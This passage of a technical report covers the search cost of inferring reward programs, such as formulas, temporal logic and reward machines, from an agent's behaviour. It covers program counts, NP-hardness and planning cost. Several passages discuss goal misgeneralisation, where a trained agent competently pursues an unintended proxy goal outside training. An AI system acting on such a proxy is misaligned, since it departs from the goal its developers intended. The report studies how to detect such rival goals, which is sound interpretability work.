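# The search cost of inferring reward programs from an agent's behaviour

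## Reward programs, trajectories and what a search has to do

Programmatic reward inference is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that tries to explain an agent's behaviour by finding a short program that would account for it if the program were the agent's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain behaviour already observed. The usual methods represent this reward as a set of weights or a neural network, while programmatic methods use a formula, a finite automaton or a piece of code, which a person can read and check. But a small change to a program's text can change its meaning entirely, so there is no gradient to follow and the investigator has to search among programs. Such searches quickly come to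 require a lot of computation, and what the investigator can claim about rival goals depends on how much of the space the search covered.

### From behaviour back to reward

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, that an agent passes through as it follows its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

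In the inverse problem, the investigator knows the MDP except for r. She also has a batch of trajectories or, in more idealised work, the policy itself, and she looks for reward programs under which that behaviour would be optimal, or at least likely. The policy gives her more information, because trajectories only let her estimate it and show nothing about situations the agent never met.

A reward program is any program, formula or automaton that maps states or trajectories to reward. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, give one for a small grid with a key and a locked door. It takes the trajectory so far and returns a reward for every step, so it can penalise an agent that drops the key before unlocking the door without penalising one that drops it afterwards. Zhou and Li leave the sizes of the rewards blank and infer them from an expert's trajectories.

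### Why a list of goals and not one fitted reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling a reward does not change behaviour. Two substantively different rewards may also both make the observed behaviour optimal, because the environment contains no situation where their optimal actions differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even in the infinite limit.

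For someone studying a trained system, the worrying reward programs are those that give the same rewards during training but different rewards later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. In a maze with no other object, "reach red things", "reach crosses" and "reach red crosses" earn the same reward. They then put 108 agents, most of them trained on two objects in succession, into mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Training had not settled these choices, but they were fairly orderly, since a model with one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

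Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal outside training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to a proxy goal that rewards much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in deployment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce it. A method that fits one reward to the red-cross agent would return one of the three descriptions, chosen by the method's tie-break. Listing all three shows that the question is open and suggests testing the agent in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross.

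*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an investigator often doesn't need to identify the reward uniquely, since all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. This holds as long as the application stays the same. If the agent moves to a new environment, those rewards may lead to different outcomes.

### One goal in three notations

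*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an office floor laid out as a grid. A robot has to pick up coffee at one spot and deliver it to another without breaking any decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. A labelling function maps the raw grid coordinates to symbols or predicates, such as "coffee", "office" and "decoration", and the reward program reads those instead of the coordinates.

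As an expression over the current state, the goal is

`(at_office and has_coffee) and nothing_broken`

An expression over the current state can specify the robot's reward only if the state records whether the robot is carrying coffee and whether it has broken anything. If the state is just the robot's location, no such expression can give the right reward, because the same step into the office should earn a reward on one occasion and none on another.

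Linear temporal logic puts the past and future into the formula instead. It adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time, which *Skill Machines* (2022) gives as next, always, until and eventually. With U for "until" and ¬ for "not", and with coffee, office and decorations all in different cells, the goal becomes

`¬decoration U (coffee and (¬decoration U office))`

That is, the robot touches no decoration until it reaches the coffee, and from then on touches none until it reaches the office.

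A reward machine is a finite automaton with a set of nodes, a starting node, a rule that gives the next node from the current node and label, and a rule that gives the reward for that move. (The literature often calls the nodes "states", but this report uses "nodes" to distinguish them from the states of the environment.) The reward machine for the coffee task starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ on the coffee label. In u₁, the office label gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A decoration label ends the episode from either node with no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that one node is enough for any reward that depends only on the present step. The coffee task needs a second node because the office label gives a reward only if the coffee label came earlier.

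The notations overlap a good deal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes temporal formulas, which specify what should happen, from reward machines, which specify step by step how the agent earns its reward. For tasks that end, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) treats reward machines as the more general language, and *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits work from 2019 with an automatic translation of formulas into reward machines. For tasks that never end, temporal logic can express conditions on the infinite sequence that reward machines cannot.

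Each notation has a grammar, the rules that determine which reward programs can be written and so which goals a search can consider. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is its form, and its semantics is what the form stands for, which in their main example is a preference ordering over policies. Different forms can stand for the same preferences, so a long list of programs may contain only a few distinct goals. A grammar can also be unable to express some goals. Reward machines, for example, cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, so a search over reward machines will never find one.

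### Two running examples

The first example is a toy grammar made from the coffee task. Its five leaves are three yes/no predicates (`at_office`, `has_coffee`, `nothing_broken`) and two numbers (`0` and `1`). Its three binary operators are `and`, `or` and `plus`. Each leaf is a program, and any two programs joined by an operator make another. A program gives a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A program's length is its number of operators, so the coffee goal has length 2. The grammar also contains `nothing_broken and (has_coffee and at_office)`, which is the same goal in another order, and oddities like `0 and has_coffee`, which joins a number to a yes/no predicate.

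The second is the patrol task, which *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) takes from earlier work on reward machines. The environment is a 4-by-4 grid with 16 states. The agent can move in four directions and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The labelling function gives each cell the name of its room, and the agent must visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order. The reward machine for this task has four nodes, one for each room the agent may have to visit next. Suppose the agent passes through three cells of room A, one of B and one of C, so that the machine reads AAABC. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on the first A, stays there for the other two, then moves to u₂ on B and to u₃ on C. It stays in u₃ until the agent reaches room D.

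Length for a reward machine counts nodes, so the patrol machine has length 4.

### What counts as a fit

A candidate is consistent if the observed behaviour does not rule it out under the stated test, so the set of consistent candidates depends on the test. The simplest test is to solve the MDP with the candidate as its reward and check whether the observed policy is optimal. In the toy grammar, the programs `0` and `1` pass this test whatever the agent does. They are also among the shortest programs, so a search that starts with the shortest programs and stops at its first success would return a constant reward, which is consistent with the behaviour but uninformative about it.

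A stricter test assumes that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices, λH(π(· | s)), where H is the entropy of the action probabilities and λ sets the size of the bonus. Every reward then has exactly one optimal policy. Under a constant reward, the agent chooses all actions equally often, so any steady preference for one action rules out constant rewards. Zhou and Li use a different statistical test, looking for the program whose optimal trajectories a trained classifier cannot tell from the expert's.

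Shehab and colleagues also make the entropy assumption, and they use it to test reward machines before computing any reward values. A patrolling agent in a given cell of room B heads to C if it has come from A, but if it started in B, it still has to go to A. Because the action probabilities differ in the same cell, the two histories must lead the machine to different nodes. Such a pair of histories is a negative example, and a single one rules out every one-node machine. A machine's transitions are consistent if they send the two histories in every such pair to different nodes. A second step then computes rewards that make the policy optimal. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same policy over histories, and observing the agent in that environment cannot distinguish them.

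Whether a candidate is consistent also depends on how much behaviour the investigator has seen. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the labelling function is unknown as well, so the method has to work out which cells belong together. With patrol histories of up to six steps, 1,152 combinations of machine and labelling function were consistent. With nine steps, 36 were consistent, all of them the same solution with the nodes and labels renamed.

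### What a search costs and when it may stop

The simplest search, plain enumeration, writes down one candidate after another and tests each. Its cost is a product:

total time = number of candidates tested × average time to test one

Testing a million candidates at a hundredth of a second each takes 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. The number of candidates grows with program length, because every further operator or node multiplies the ways to build a program. The time per test depends mainly on the state space, because a test usually involves planning in the whole MDP. With a reward machine, a longer program also increases the time per test, because the planner must keep track of both cell and node. The patrol task then has up to 16 × 4 = 64 situations instead of 16. This calculation does not apply to methods that pass the constraints to a SAT solver, because they do not test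 candidates one by one. A SAT solver finds true/false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist.

A complete search finds or rules out every candidate up to a stated length. The investigator can then say that no other program in this grammar, up to this length, fits this behaviour under this test. The claim is false without those qualifiers. If the labelling function reports only rooms, no machine on the list describes the goal of a patrol agent that cares about one particular cell of room A. The list may also contain machines that differ only on label sequences the environment never produces. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions this possibility in a footnote. Those machines could reward different things in a building with another floor plan.

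Many searches stop at the first candidate that fits. If they try candidates in order of length, they show that nothing shorter fits, but not whether others of the same length or longer do. The 2025 paper by Shehab and colleagues has an example in which this leaves out many candidates. A robot must stack blocks in configuration a and then b, without passing through configuration d. Success gives a reward of 1 forever, while passing through d gives 0.2 and then nothing more. In both cases the robot acts at random from then on, so its behaviour does not show which ending it has reached. The true machine has four nodes. With four nodes allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines. Four nodes with a fixed start allow at most six renamings of any one machine, so at least 167 of these differ in structure. With three nodes allowed, the solver found a single machine up to renaming.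 The paper's standard algorithm starts with one node and adds nodes until something fits, so here it would return the three-node machine and never reach the four-node machines, including the true one.

Sampling gives up even the guarantee about shorter programs. *GRACE* (2025) has language models write reward functions in Python from demonstrations and refine them by an evolutionary procedure. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) sample programs to generate games like those people invent, not to explain an agent. They draw from an infinite set, which no search could exhaust. A rival goal may be missing from such a sample because it fits the behaviour badly or because the sampler never produced it. Zhou and Li accept this limitation because direct search in the space of programs is combinatorial and, they write, "can easily become intractable".

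## How the number of candidate programs grows with length

In plain enumeration, each added operator multiplies the number of expressions to test by a factor that levels off. For reward machines, the factor keeps growing as nodes are added.

### Expressions and formulas

An expression made of binary operators is a tree, with operators where it branches and predicates or numbers at its leaves. Every operator joins two programs into one, so a tree with n operators always has n + 1 leaves. To write one down, choose a shape for the tree, one of b operators for each branching point and one of v symbols for each leaf. The number of shapes is the Catalan number, (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!). This gives

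number of expressions with n operators = Catalan(n) × bⁿ × vⁿ⁺¹

The toy grammar has b = 3 and v = 5. The last column assumes a hundredth of a second per test.

| Operators | Tree shapes | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75 | under 1 second |
| 2 | 2 | 2,250 | 23 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 84,375 | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 14 | 3,543,750 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 42 | 159,468,750 | 18 days |
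| 6 | 132 | 7,517,812,500 | 2.4 years |

The counts ignore types, so they include programs such as `0 and has_coffee`. They also include the coffee goal 12 times at length 2, once for each order and grouping of its three predicates.

Going from n to n + 1 operators multiplies the count by bv × (4n + 2)/(n + 2). The fraction tends to 4, so the growth factor tends to 4bv, which is 60 here. The factor is 30 from one operator to two and about 47 from five to six. A computer 60 times as fast can therefore search programs with roughly one more operator in the same time. Nearly all the work is spent on the longest programs, since there are only about 2% as many programs with five operators or fewer as there are with six.

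Widening the grammar also increases the number of candidates. One more predicate multiplies the number of six-operator programs by (6/5)⁷, or about 3.6. An investigator who is unsure which features the agent cares about can include them all, but then she has to stop the search at a shorter program length.

Temporal formulas also have operators that take a single argument, such as "eventually". Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study a logic with next, eventually, always, "and" and "or", and measure a formula's size by its symbols, counting operators and leaves alike. Writing F for "eventually", one round of the patrol is

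`F (A and F (B and F (C and F D)))`

which has 11 symbols. Mascle and colleagues show that an alphabet of s letters allows at most (4s + 20)ᵏ formulas of size up to k. With four rooms and k = 11, that is 36¹¹, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷. The bound is very loose, because it lets any symbol stand at any point of the tree, even a letter where the tree branches. An exact count is easy to build up from smaller sizes. A formula of size k has either one of three single-argument operators on top of a formula of size k − 1, or "and" or "or" on top of two formulas whose sizes add up to k − 1. Adding these up gives about 416 million formulas of size 11 or less. That is still a long search, but it is some 300 million times shorter than the bound suggests.

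### Reward machines

A reward machine's transition table specifies the next node for every combination of current node and label. With n nodes and k labels, the table has nk entries, and each entry can be any of the n nodes, so there are nⁿᵏ possible tables. The patrol machine has four nodes and four labels, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables. Testing them all at a hundredth of a second each would take about 16 months, even without testing different reward values.

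| Nodes (with 4 labels) | Transition tables | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 531,441 | about 2,100 |
| 4 | 4,294,967,296 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 22,200 |

Adding a fifth node enlarges the search far more than adding a fifth operator, but the two are not comparable units because each node adds a whole row to the table.

The number of labels can itself be large. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a label is the set of all propositions true at a given step, so p propositions make 2ᵖ labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the coffee task with three propositions (coffee, office, obstacle) and a machine with four nodes, two of which stand for success and failure. Eight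 labels and four nodes allow 4³² tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Only four of the eight labels occur in the example's ten-cell office, and counting only those reduces the number of tables to 4¹⁶. But an investigator who does this learns nothing about what the agent would do if someone put the coffee on top of an obstacle.

If the labelling function is also unknown, the investigator has to try every machine with every labelling. In the patrol grid, suppose the investigator knows the room of one cell and has to guess the other 15. With 4¹⁶ machines and 4¹⁵ labellings, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Verginis and colleagues avoid trying them all. Their agent receives rewards as it explores with unreliable sensors, keeps a probability for each proposition in each cell, and infers a machine from the most likely labelling alone. This takes much less computation, but that labelling may be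 wrong. In their example, when a few cells are mislabelled, no reward machine can express the true task, because the labels no longer distinguish the cells that matter.

### How many of the programs are different

Many of these programs specify the same goal. The best published counts that exclude such duplicates come from symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits numerical data. Most symbolic regression software samples formulas, but a few researchers have enumerated them.

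Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated every formula of up to ten symbols using one variable, a placeholder for a numerical constant, and six operators (plus, minus, times, divide, power and inverse). Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used almost the same symbols and a maximum length of twelve.

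| Enumeration | Most symbols | Trees | Distinct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | 10 | 5.2 million | 134,234 |
| Kronberger and colleagues | 10 | about 4 million | 80,407 |
| Kronberger and colleagues | 12 | about 170 million | 1,083,803 |

Kronberger and colleagues report about 50 trees per distinct formula at ten symbols. The figure of 170 million comes from applying the counting rule above to their grammar. In this range, each additional symbol multiplies the number of trees by about 6.4 and the number of distinct formulas by about 3.7. Removing duplicates therefore eliminates a larger share of the trees as formulas lengthen, but the number of distinct formulas still grows exponentially.

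The two counts at ten symbols probably differ because the later software detects more duplicates. It still misses some. Kronberger and colleagues, for example, found equivalent formulas among their five best. Missed duplicates slow a search but don't make it incomplete.

Bartlett and colleagues used their list to look for rivals to the Friedmann equation, the standard account of how the universe expands. They fitted the formulas to two sets of data on that expansion, 32 measurements based on ageing stars and 1,590 supernovae, and ranked each formula by the information needed to state both the formula and its errors. About 40 formulas ranked above the Friedmann equation. The researchers concluded that these data do not single out the standard model.

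The number of serious rivals depends on the data as well as the grammar. Kronberger and colleagues found that between 0.01% and 1% of formulas came reasonably close to the best fit, depending on the dataset. With a million distinct formulas, that range is about 100 to 10,000 serious rivals.

All of these searches had a single input variable. In *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021) allowed several, and report that enumeration scales poorly as variables are added. They kept the search manageable by forbidding some structures, such as a sine inside a logarithm, and by stopping after 200,000 formulas. They describe their approach as "a complete search in an incomplete search space", but the search was incomplete even within that space on any problem where the cap cut it short.

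### The cost of numerical constants

A grammar that allows arbitrary numbers can contain infinitely many programs of the same length. Researchers usually handle this by enumerating formulas with blanks for the numbers and fitting the blanks to the data, as Zhou and Li do with the sizes of rewards. This keeps the number of formulas of each length finite, but testing each formula then requires solving an optimisation problem.

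Bartlett and colleagues' list contains 134,234 distinct formulas, of which 119,861 have parameters to fit. An optimiser can get stuck on values that are only locally best, so they ran it from up to 30 random starting points per formula. In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) reports that a full run with ten symbols takes about 200 CPU-hours, and estimates that far more computing power would extend this by only about one symbol. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), which applies the method to models of the early universe, stops at eight or nine symbols.

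Kronberger and colleagues later sped up the enumeration. Their software listed all the distinct formulas up to twelve symbols in 5 to 10 hours on one core of a desktop computer. But fitting the constants to a single dataset on galaxies then took about 5 days on 320 cores. That is about 38,400 core-hours, or roughly two minutes of computing per formula.

Fitting can take even longer with reward programs, because every trial value may require planning in the MDP again. If the optimiser needs ten planning runs from each of 30 starting points, the 84,375 toy programs with three operators would take almost three days instead of 14 minutes. Shehab and colleagues' method for reward machines can avoid some of this work because it determines the transitions before computing any rewards.

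Constants also weaken what an investigator can conclude from a finished search. Kammerer and colleagues' program visits each structure only once, and on some benchmark problems it reached the right structure but fitted the wrong constants, so it missed the true formula. Bartlett and colleagues guarantee the best formula only if the optimiser finds the best constants. An investigator who finds no rival with blanks in it therefore knows only that her optimiser found no values that fit, and such values may still exist. Kronberger, Kammerer and colleagues avoided the problem in *Cluster Analysis of a Symbolic Regression Search Space* (2021) by leaving constants out of the grammar, which gave about 160,000 distinct formulas.

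### Can a cleverer method avoid the count?

A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a computer can sort them instantly without trying each order. To argue that program search has no such shortcut, theorists compare it with problems for which no one has found one.

NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

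For reward machines, the problem is to decide whether some machine with at most k nodes reproduces a given set of label sequences and their rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is NP-complete for Mealy machines (automata that produce an output on each transition, including reward machines). This follows from a 1978 result by Gold about automata that accept or reject words. For those automata, as Mascle and colleagues recount, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within even a polynomial factor of the smallest size unless P = NP (every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time).

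The difficulty carries over to the inverse problem, where the investigator sees only actions and no rewards. The negative examples here are pairs of words that the machine must send to different nodes. Any instance of Gold's problem can be converted into such examples by pairing every word to be accepted with every word to be rejected. Some machine with k nodes separates every pair exactly when some automaton with k nodes sorts the words correctly. Finding the smallest consistent machine is therefore NP-hard if the negative examples can be arbitrary, though an agent in a real building may never produce such difficult ones.

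In temporal logic, the problem is to decide whether some formula of size at most k is true of every sequence in one set and false of every sequence in another. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, proved this NP-complete for three restricted sets of operators. With Mascle, they then covered every combination of the five operators in their logic. With a fixed alphabet, the problem is NP-complete if the grammar contains "next" with either "and" or "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". If the grammar contains none of these pairs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The patrol formula needs "eventually" with "and", so the problem is NP-complete for any grammar that can express it. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extends the hardness result to full linear temporal logic over infinite sequences.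 Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, show that the problem is NP-complete for that logic and two related ones when formulas may use any number of binary operators. When that number is limited, the difficulty depends on the logic.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, give the simplest of these proofs. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether given whole numbers, each used as often as you like, can add up to a target. With 6, 10 and 15, for example, you can reach 31 but not 29. They use the numbers as the inputs of a single data point and the target as its output, and allow only addition. A formula that fits the point exactly exists if and only if the numbers can add up to the target. The problem stays hard when formulas may contain constants. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*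 (2024) argues that this proof has a notable limitation and offers a different proof.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Unless P = NP, these results rule out a method that is fast on every instance, but they do not show that any particular instance is slow to solve. In Virgolin and Pissis's sums, a computer can tabulate which totals up to the target are reachable, so only instances with many-digit numbers can be hard. Nothing about the patrol task suggests a puzzle of that kind.

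Mascle and colleagues describe a plain enumeration whose running time is exponential in formula size but only linear in the number and length of the sequences, and they remark that it may be suitable for small sizes. An investigator who cares only about goals of up to, say, seven symbols can therefore add more trajectories without much trouble, but extending the claim to longer goals increases the running time exponentially.

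But ordinary instances can be slow too. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* uses SAT solvers because the problem is hard, but reports that they do not scale to large problems and that polynomial-time heuristics are often necessary. Knowing that the problem is NP-hard is not enough to predict whether a particular instance will be slow, so an investigator has to run the search and time it.

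The definition of NP requires short, quickly checkable evidence only for yes answers, which also affects claims about rival goals. Someone who finds a short program that fits the agent's behaviour can show it to others, who can check it quickly. But there is in general no known short proof that no program up to that length fits, so others have to trust that her search was complete, repeat it, or check a proof that may be very long.

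## How the state space raises the cost of testing one candidate

The estimates so far assumed that each test takes a hundredth of a second, but the actual time depends on what the investigator wants to know about the candidate. Running the program on a recorded trajectory shows how much reward the agent would have collected, and takes time proportional to the trajectory's length. Finding out whether the behaviour is optimal or likely under the program takes much longer, because the investigator has to compare it with everything else the agent could have done. This comparison requires planning over the whole environment, so the time it takes depends on the number of states.

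Suppose a robot on an open floor fetches coffee on its way to an office 12 steps straight ahead. The coffee is two cells to the side of the halfway point, so the trip takes 16 steps, and the episode ends at the office. The program `at_office` and the full coffee goal both give this trajectory a reward of 1 on the last step. Planning distinguishes them, because a robot rewarded only for being at the office would have gone straight there in 12 steps, and its reward would have been discounted less.

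### Planning by value iteration

Value iteration is a simple and common way to plan. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward the agent can still collect from each state, starting at zero everywhere. One sweep visits every state s and computes, for every action a,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [reward for the move + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The sweep then sets V(s) to the largest of these Q-values. The sweeps stop once V hardly changes, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest Q-value.

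A corridor of four cells has an office at its right-hand end, with a reward of 1 for entering the office and γ = 0.9. The first sweep gives the cell next to the office a value of 1. The second gives the next cell to the left 0.9, and two more sweeps give the remaining cells 0.81 and 0.729. Two steps from the office, moving right is now worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729, so an agent that moves left there is not behaving optimally under this reward.

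A sweep takes one small step of arithmetic for each combination of state, action and possible next state. In the patrol grid, if a move can end in the intended cell or in either of two neighbours, a sweep takes 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 steps. The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ, because each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting size takes up to 66 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and up to 688 when γ = 0.99.

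Planning is easier in theory than program search. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) note in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that MDPs can be solved efficiently in theory, though large ones still call for better practical algorithms. For environments without chance, Madani (2002) proved in *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* that value iteration finds the cycle with the highest average reward in a number of sweeps proportional to n², where n is the number of states. With m possible moves across all states, the total running time is proportional to mn². A grid has about four moves per cell, so doubling its side multiplies this worst-case bound by 64. Planning can still take a long time because n can be enormous.

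### How states multiply

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. They describe each state by yes/no features that give the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. With k independent features there are 2ᵏ states, so 10 features give 1,024 states, 20 give about a million and 30 about a billion.

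A reward machine multiplies the number of states by its number of nodes. Shehab and colleagues call the set of all state-node pairs the product, which has 16 × 4 = 64 pairs in the patrol task. Each action still has only three possible outcomes, since the new cell's label determines the next node, so a sweep takes four times as much computation as before, not 16 times. If each room has four cells, at most 48 of the pairs can occur after the first step, because the machine moves to its next node as soon as the agent enters the room it is waiting for. For example, the agent is never in room B while the machine waits for B.

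Using a reward machine's nodes to remember past events can add far fewer states than recording those events in the environment's state. Suppose a floor has ten decorations that can each be whole or broken. Recording all of them in the state multiplies the number of states by 1,024, while a reward machine that ends the episode at the first breakage needs one extra node. The node is enough only because a broken decoration doesn't affect how the robot moves, whereas a locked door does and so has to be part of the state whatever the candidate rewards.

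More expressive machines can make the product infinite. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) lets a machine's transitions depend on the whole trajectory, for example on how often the agent has opened a door. Each product state therefore pairs a node with the trajectory so far, and value iteration cannot sweep through all these states.

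### The planner inside the likelihood

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate reward a probability instead of a yes or no. It assumes that the agent usually, but not always, chooses the better action:

P(a | s, reward) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. The likelihood of the behaviour is the product of these probabilities over all observed steps. Multiplying it by a prior, which may favour short programs, gives a score proportional to the candidate's probability. In the corridor, with α = 10, an agent two steps from the office moves right with probability 85%, compared with 50% under the program `0`.

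Testing a new reward means computing new Q-values, which Ramachandran and Amir call "an expensive operation". The arithmetic that follows is quick. Chan and van der Schaar, in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), list repeated planning among the main limitations of earlier methods, which sample one reward after another and plan for each.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, on three small grids. PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw) with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144. An effective sample can take many planning runs, so these figures are not the time for a single run. PolicyWalk also infers a separate number for every state, so a larger grid increases the amount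 of inference as well as planning. A search over programs avoids the extra inference, because a program need not get longer as the grid grows.

### Length times planning time

In the coffee task on a 4-by-4 grid, the state records the robot's cell, whether it has coffee and whether anything is broken, which makes 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. With three outcomes per action, value iteration with γ = 0.9 takes about 51,000 small steps. A computer that does 100 million of these per second needs about half a millisecond, so one millisecond per candidate is a reasonable assumption. In the table, that millisecond is multiplied by the number of programs in the toy grammar, and planning time is assumed to grow in proportion to the number of cells.

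| Grid | Planning per candidate | 4 operators | 5 operators | 6 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 1 millisecond | 59 minutes | 44 hours | 87 days |
| 12 by 12 | 9 milliseconds | 9 hours | 17 days | 2.1 years |
| 40 by 40 | 0.1 seconds | 4 days | 185 days | 24 years |
| 400 by 400 | 10 seconds | 1.1 years | 51 years | 2,400 years |

The last row understates the computation needed. With γ = 0.9, a reward 400 steps away is discounted to less than a billionth of a billionth of its value, so a robot that crosses such a floor must discount future rewards much less, which means planning takes more sweeps.

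A hundredfold increase in cells lengthens the search about twice as much as adding a sixth operator. Extra features are worse because they can increase both the number of programs and the number of states. If a yes/no predicate is added to the grammar and the state has to record it, the number of six-operator programs rises by a factor of 3.6 and the number of states doubles, so the search takes about seven times as long.

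For reward machines, the number of candidates affects the search time far more than the planning needed to test each one. Testing all 4.3 billion four-node transition tables for the patrol task at a millisecond each would take 50 days. Adding a fifth node would make each test take only a quarter longer, but the whole search would take about 3,800 years.

### One plan for many goals

Planning done to test one candidate can sometimes be reused for another. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer what someone wants from the route they take. Its candidates are desires that combine three locations on a small map with "and", "or" and "then", as in "A or B, then C". The model enumerates these desires from the simplest up and gives longer ones a lower prior. For each desire, it lists the sequences of locations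 that would satisfy it, uses planning in an MDP to compute how much effort each would take, and assumes that the agent tends to choose one that takes little effort.

The researchers don't say how many desires they enumerated. But Velez-Ginorio (2021), in *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, a thesis on the same model, shows candidates with three operators, such as "(A and C) or (B then A)". With three locations and three kinds of operator, there are 11,451 expressions of up to three operators, counting duplicates. The thesis also explains why planning for them takes little computation. Solving one MDP per location gives the best route there from anywhere on the map, and the cost of "A then C" is the cost of reaching A plus the cost of going from A to C, so three planning runs are enough for all 11,451 expressions.

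This sharing works only because every goal in the grammar consists of places to reach. A goal such as "Reach the office without stepping on a decoration" would need its own plan, because the condition changes the route.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also tried a version without planning, which gives a desire a likelihood of 1 if the route satisfies it and 0 otherwise. This amounts to running the program on the trajectory. They asked 33 people to rate three candidate desires for each of 19 maps. The ratings correlated at 0.92 with the full model and at 0.80 with the version without planning. On one map, the agent goes to A and then to C, which satisfies both "A then C" and "A and C". The full model rates "A then C" higher, because an agent that wanted both in any order could just as well have started with C. Participants also rated "A then C" higher, but the version without planning did not.

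The thesis adds two experiments with routes that stop partway, where the comparison model largely ignores the cost of a route. That model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.50 and 0.06, compared with 0.96 for the full model in both experiments. The second of these asked about a factory's maintenance procedure instead of an agent's desires. All these figures measure agreement with human observers, who could be wrong about the agent, but they still show how much information about goals a test loses when it ignores the routes not taken.

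### Faster tests that stay exact

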